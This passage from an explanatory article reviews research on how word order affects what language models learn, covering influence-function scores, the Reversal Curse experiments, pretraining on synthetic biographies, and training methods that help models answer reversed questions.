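The team noticed the pattern in the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", in which only the name counts towards the score. The top sequences varied in wording, especially for the larger models, but a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name.

Because scoring a sentence requires no training, the team could test the pattern on sentences they wrote themselves. They invented two facts that the models could not already know: that Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and that a substance called gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium. For the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", they compared these versions of the training sentence:

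| Training sentence | Influence on "Zorald Pfaff" |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the name last | High |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Name removed | Near zero |
| Unrelated sentence | Near zero |
| Name first, then the office | Much lower |
| Name first, with the office removed | About the same as with the office |

In the last two rows, a sentence that began with Zorald Pfaff and then mentioned the presidency scored no higher than one with the same opening that didn't mention it. The remaining influence therefore came from the name, and the relation between the man and the office added nothing. The results for gleem were similar, and the team reports the same pattern for real facts.

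Influence also depended on order for translation. One query was an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. Most of its 100 most influential sequences also had English text followed by Mandarin. Swapping the two languages reduced influence by at least a factor of ten, according to the paper. In the printed example, on the 52-billion-parameter model, influence falls by only a factor of four, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Subtracting that leaves 0.096 for the English-first version and 0.010 for the Mandarin-first version, a drop of about a factor of ten.

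### Why a gradient depends on word order

Grosse and colleagues suggest that word order matters because a transformer's layers do different jobs. The lower layers begin processing the words read so far, and the top layers predict exactly which word comes next. In "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the lower layers should therefore represent the office and the top layers the name. If the name comes first, these roles switch. Each layer has its own parameters, so changing what the lower layers store about Washington does not directly change how the top layers predict his name.

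A simplified calculation leads to a similar result. Let $a$ and $s$ be the two lists that K-FAC separates, a layer's incoming activations and the gradients at its outputs. Ignoring curvature, the match between a query token $q$ and a training token $m$ is

$$(a_q\cdot a_m)\,(s_q\cdot s_m)$$

The match is large only if the layer receives similar input in both cases and both tokens push its output in a similar direction. If each of these factors is 0.9 when the sentence has the same order as the query, the match is their product, 0.81. In the reversed sentence, the model has read the name and is predicting the office, so each factor might be 0.1 and the match 0.01. The calculation also suggests why the name alone keeps some influence, since predicting "Pfaff" after "Zorald" is much the same task in both sentences.

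Both arguments concern a small update to a finished model. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that during a full training run a model might learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear processes that influence functions do not capture, a possibility that only training experiments could rule out.

### Training on facts in one order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions. The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description in another 30. The remaining 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order it appeared in, for a total of 3,600 documents.

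The team fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them with prompts that were not in the training data. These are the results for the largest model:

| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Accuracy could miss a small shift towards the right answer, so the researchers also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the dataset. They ran three random seeds at each size and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

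The researchers varied the learning rate and batch size, enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, and repeated the experiment with Llama, but none of these changes made the models generalize to the reverse order. They also trained Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on instructions that paired a question with the answer to give. The models answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time when the instruction put the question first, and less than 7 percent of the time when it put the answer first.

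When the prompt contained the statement, GPT-3 reversed it correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time, depending on model size and direction. The failure is therefore in what a model learns from training, not in a general inability to reverse a statement.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, a square is a rectangle, but not every rectangle is a square. This is a small problem for the celebrity experiment, because each description was meant to fit only one person.

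### How independent the confirmation was

Berglund and colleagues describe their experiment as confirming "a closely related prediction", but they had not set out to test the influence scores. Two members of the team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, discovered the effect while working on an earlier paper about what models learn from fine-tuning. The experiment used different models and data from the study by Grosse and colleagues, and it measured the result of actual training. The two groups were in contact, however. Berglund and colleagues thank Roger Grosse for comments, and the influence study thanks Owain Evans, who managed the reversal project.

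This contact matters little, because a model either named the right person or didn't, which left almost no room for interpretation. A more serious limit is that the experiment supports the finding about word order but does not show that EK-FAC ranks the most influential passages correctly. Anyone would expect training on a sentence to help a model repeat it in the same order, so the surprising part of the prediction was that the reversed sentence would have no effect. If the simplified calculation above is roughly right, even a plain dot product of gradients would have predicted that.

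### One training sentence at a time

The celebrity experiment repeated each fact many times, but an influence score estimates the effect of one more copy. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured that effect directly by fine-tuning Phi-3, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters, on a single sentence and recording how its loss changed on other sentences. The sentences used invented words such as "klarbu" and "pimjon", and the results are averages over ten sets of words.

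Training the model on statements that A belongs to the set of B did not help it distinguish the true reversal, that B is a set containing A, from the false claim that B belongs to the set of A. Overall, influence depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. This agrees with the Astrobia scores, where the name had an effect without the relation. Putting the statements in the prompt partly solved the problem.

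The measurements were noisy, though. Matelsky and colleagues found that results varied widely with the choice of invented words, and that a sentence did not always have more influence on similar sentences than on dissimilar ones. They also tested several kinds of logical inference, not only word order, so their study is weaker evidence on this point than the celebrity experiment.

### Does the effect hold in pretraining?

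Fine-tuning adds a few facts to a finished model, so it cannot show what happens when a model learns facts during pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name, followed by six facts such as birth date, university and employer. They trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

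When the biographies had varied wording and sentence order, the models gave a named person's details with more than 96 percent accuracy. But when asked to name a person from their details, they scored close to zero, even if the question gave all six facts and asked only for a first name. The result held for larger models, for the Llama and Mistral designs, and for datasets of up to 5 million people. Accuracy at naming people improved only when the biographies put some of the facts before the name.

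These models went through a whole training run, which addresses much of the caveat about nonlinear training. But the biographies are much simpler than web text, where popular facts often appear in both orders.

Tests on GPT-4 suggest that the effect also occurs in models trained on web text. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. Given a parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This comparison favors the first direction because the pairs came from GPT-4's own answers, but GPT-3.5 and the Llama models were also better at naming the parent than the child. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 percent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 percent of the time. Neither team knew what GPT-4's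 training data contained, so neither result shows that word order was the cause.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, using each passage once as written and once with its words in reverse order. They kept names intact in 5 percent of the reversed data. Given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, the model named the celebrity 10.4 percent of the time. A standard model trained with the same amount of computation, on 2 trillion tokens, did so 3.9 percent of the time.

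The experiment shows that word order in pretraining text affects which questions a model can answer. It does not show a gap between the two directions in the standard model, which also scored 3.9 percent when asked for the parent. Because that model answered so few questions correctly in either direction, it is a poor test of whether a model can reverse facts it has learned.

### Training that reduces the effect

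The simplest remedy is to train on the reversed direction too. When Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on fictional facts, reversing the order of randomly chosen segments raised accuracy on reversed questions from 0 to 99 percent for facts with the name first, and from 4 to 70 percent for facts with the description first.

The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 percent on reversed questions about name-first facts, while Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

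In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated why such methods work. They compared standard training with two methods that blank out words and train the model to restore them. Standard training still gave close to 0 percent on reversed questions, although the models had seen many other facts in both orders. On the fictional celebrities, BERT-Large, a model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4 percent with blanked-out words. Gemma-3 4B, a standard left-to-right model, reached 45.0 percent when each training example showed the sentence with blanks and then in full. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out the name at the start of the fact. A model seems to learn to produce A from B only if its training makes it predict A.

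The same study also found that the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A simple classifier, given the difference between the representations of two facts, could not tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, even when they answer correctly in both. This fits the part of the layer explanation that says a model stores what it has read separately from what it predicts, but it does not test whether the lower layers hold one and the upper layers the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest a slightly different explanation, in which the training update changes what the middle layers store about A but not what they store about B.

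*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a remedy that adds no reversed facts. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented marriages between people with ordinary names. When trained only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model never learned to name Bob's wife. The team then added statements that carry no new information, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose to about 50 percent.

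The method is fragile. Accuracy reached nearly 100 percent when the names were single-token numbers but fell to 10 percent when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. A simpler version of the added text, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work at all.

Even so, the result shows that the failure isn't inevitable in left-to-right models. It also fits the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues, because the added sentences make the model predict "Alice", though they don't mention Bob. The sentence about Alice's husband helped with the reversed question only when the other text accompanied it. Scores for single sentences don't capture this interaction.

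### Why researchers could test this finding cleanly

The word-order finding led to the precise prediction that a model trained on a fact in one order should do no better than chance on the reversed question. The claim that larger models draw on more abstract documents is less precise. It includes no estimate of how much a thematically related document should help and no way to measure how abstract the relation is, so many different results could be made to fit it.

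Using invented facts also meant that no other text could have taught the model the answer, since nobody had written about Daphne Barrington before. Researchers cannot isolate satire or stories about survival in this way, because removing some would leave many others on the web. The claim about procedures is easier to test because researchers can invent procedures too. The pretraining experiment with arithmetic modulo 23 came close to doing so.

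Experiments could also change word order alone, because "A is B" and "B is A" contain the same words and state the same fact. A program can check whether A or B comes first. Removing every document that shares a theme with a query would also change the vocabulary, style and facts in the training data, and someone would have to decide which documents share the theme.

Finally, the drop from 96.7 to 0.1 percent was large enough to see in a single run, despite the noise between runs. If the claim about abstraction is right, removing thematic documents should only reduce the performance of a large model and a small one by different amounts. Each loss may be small, so measuring the difference between them would take many more training runs.
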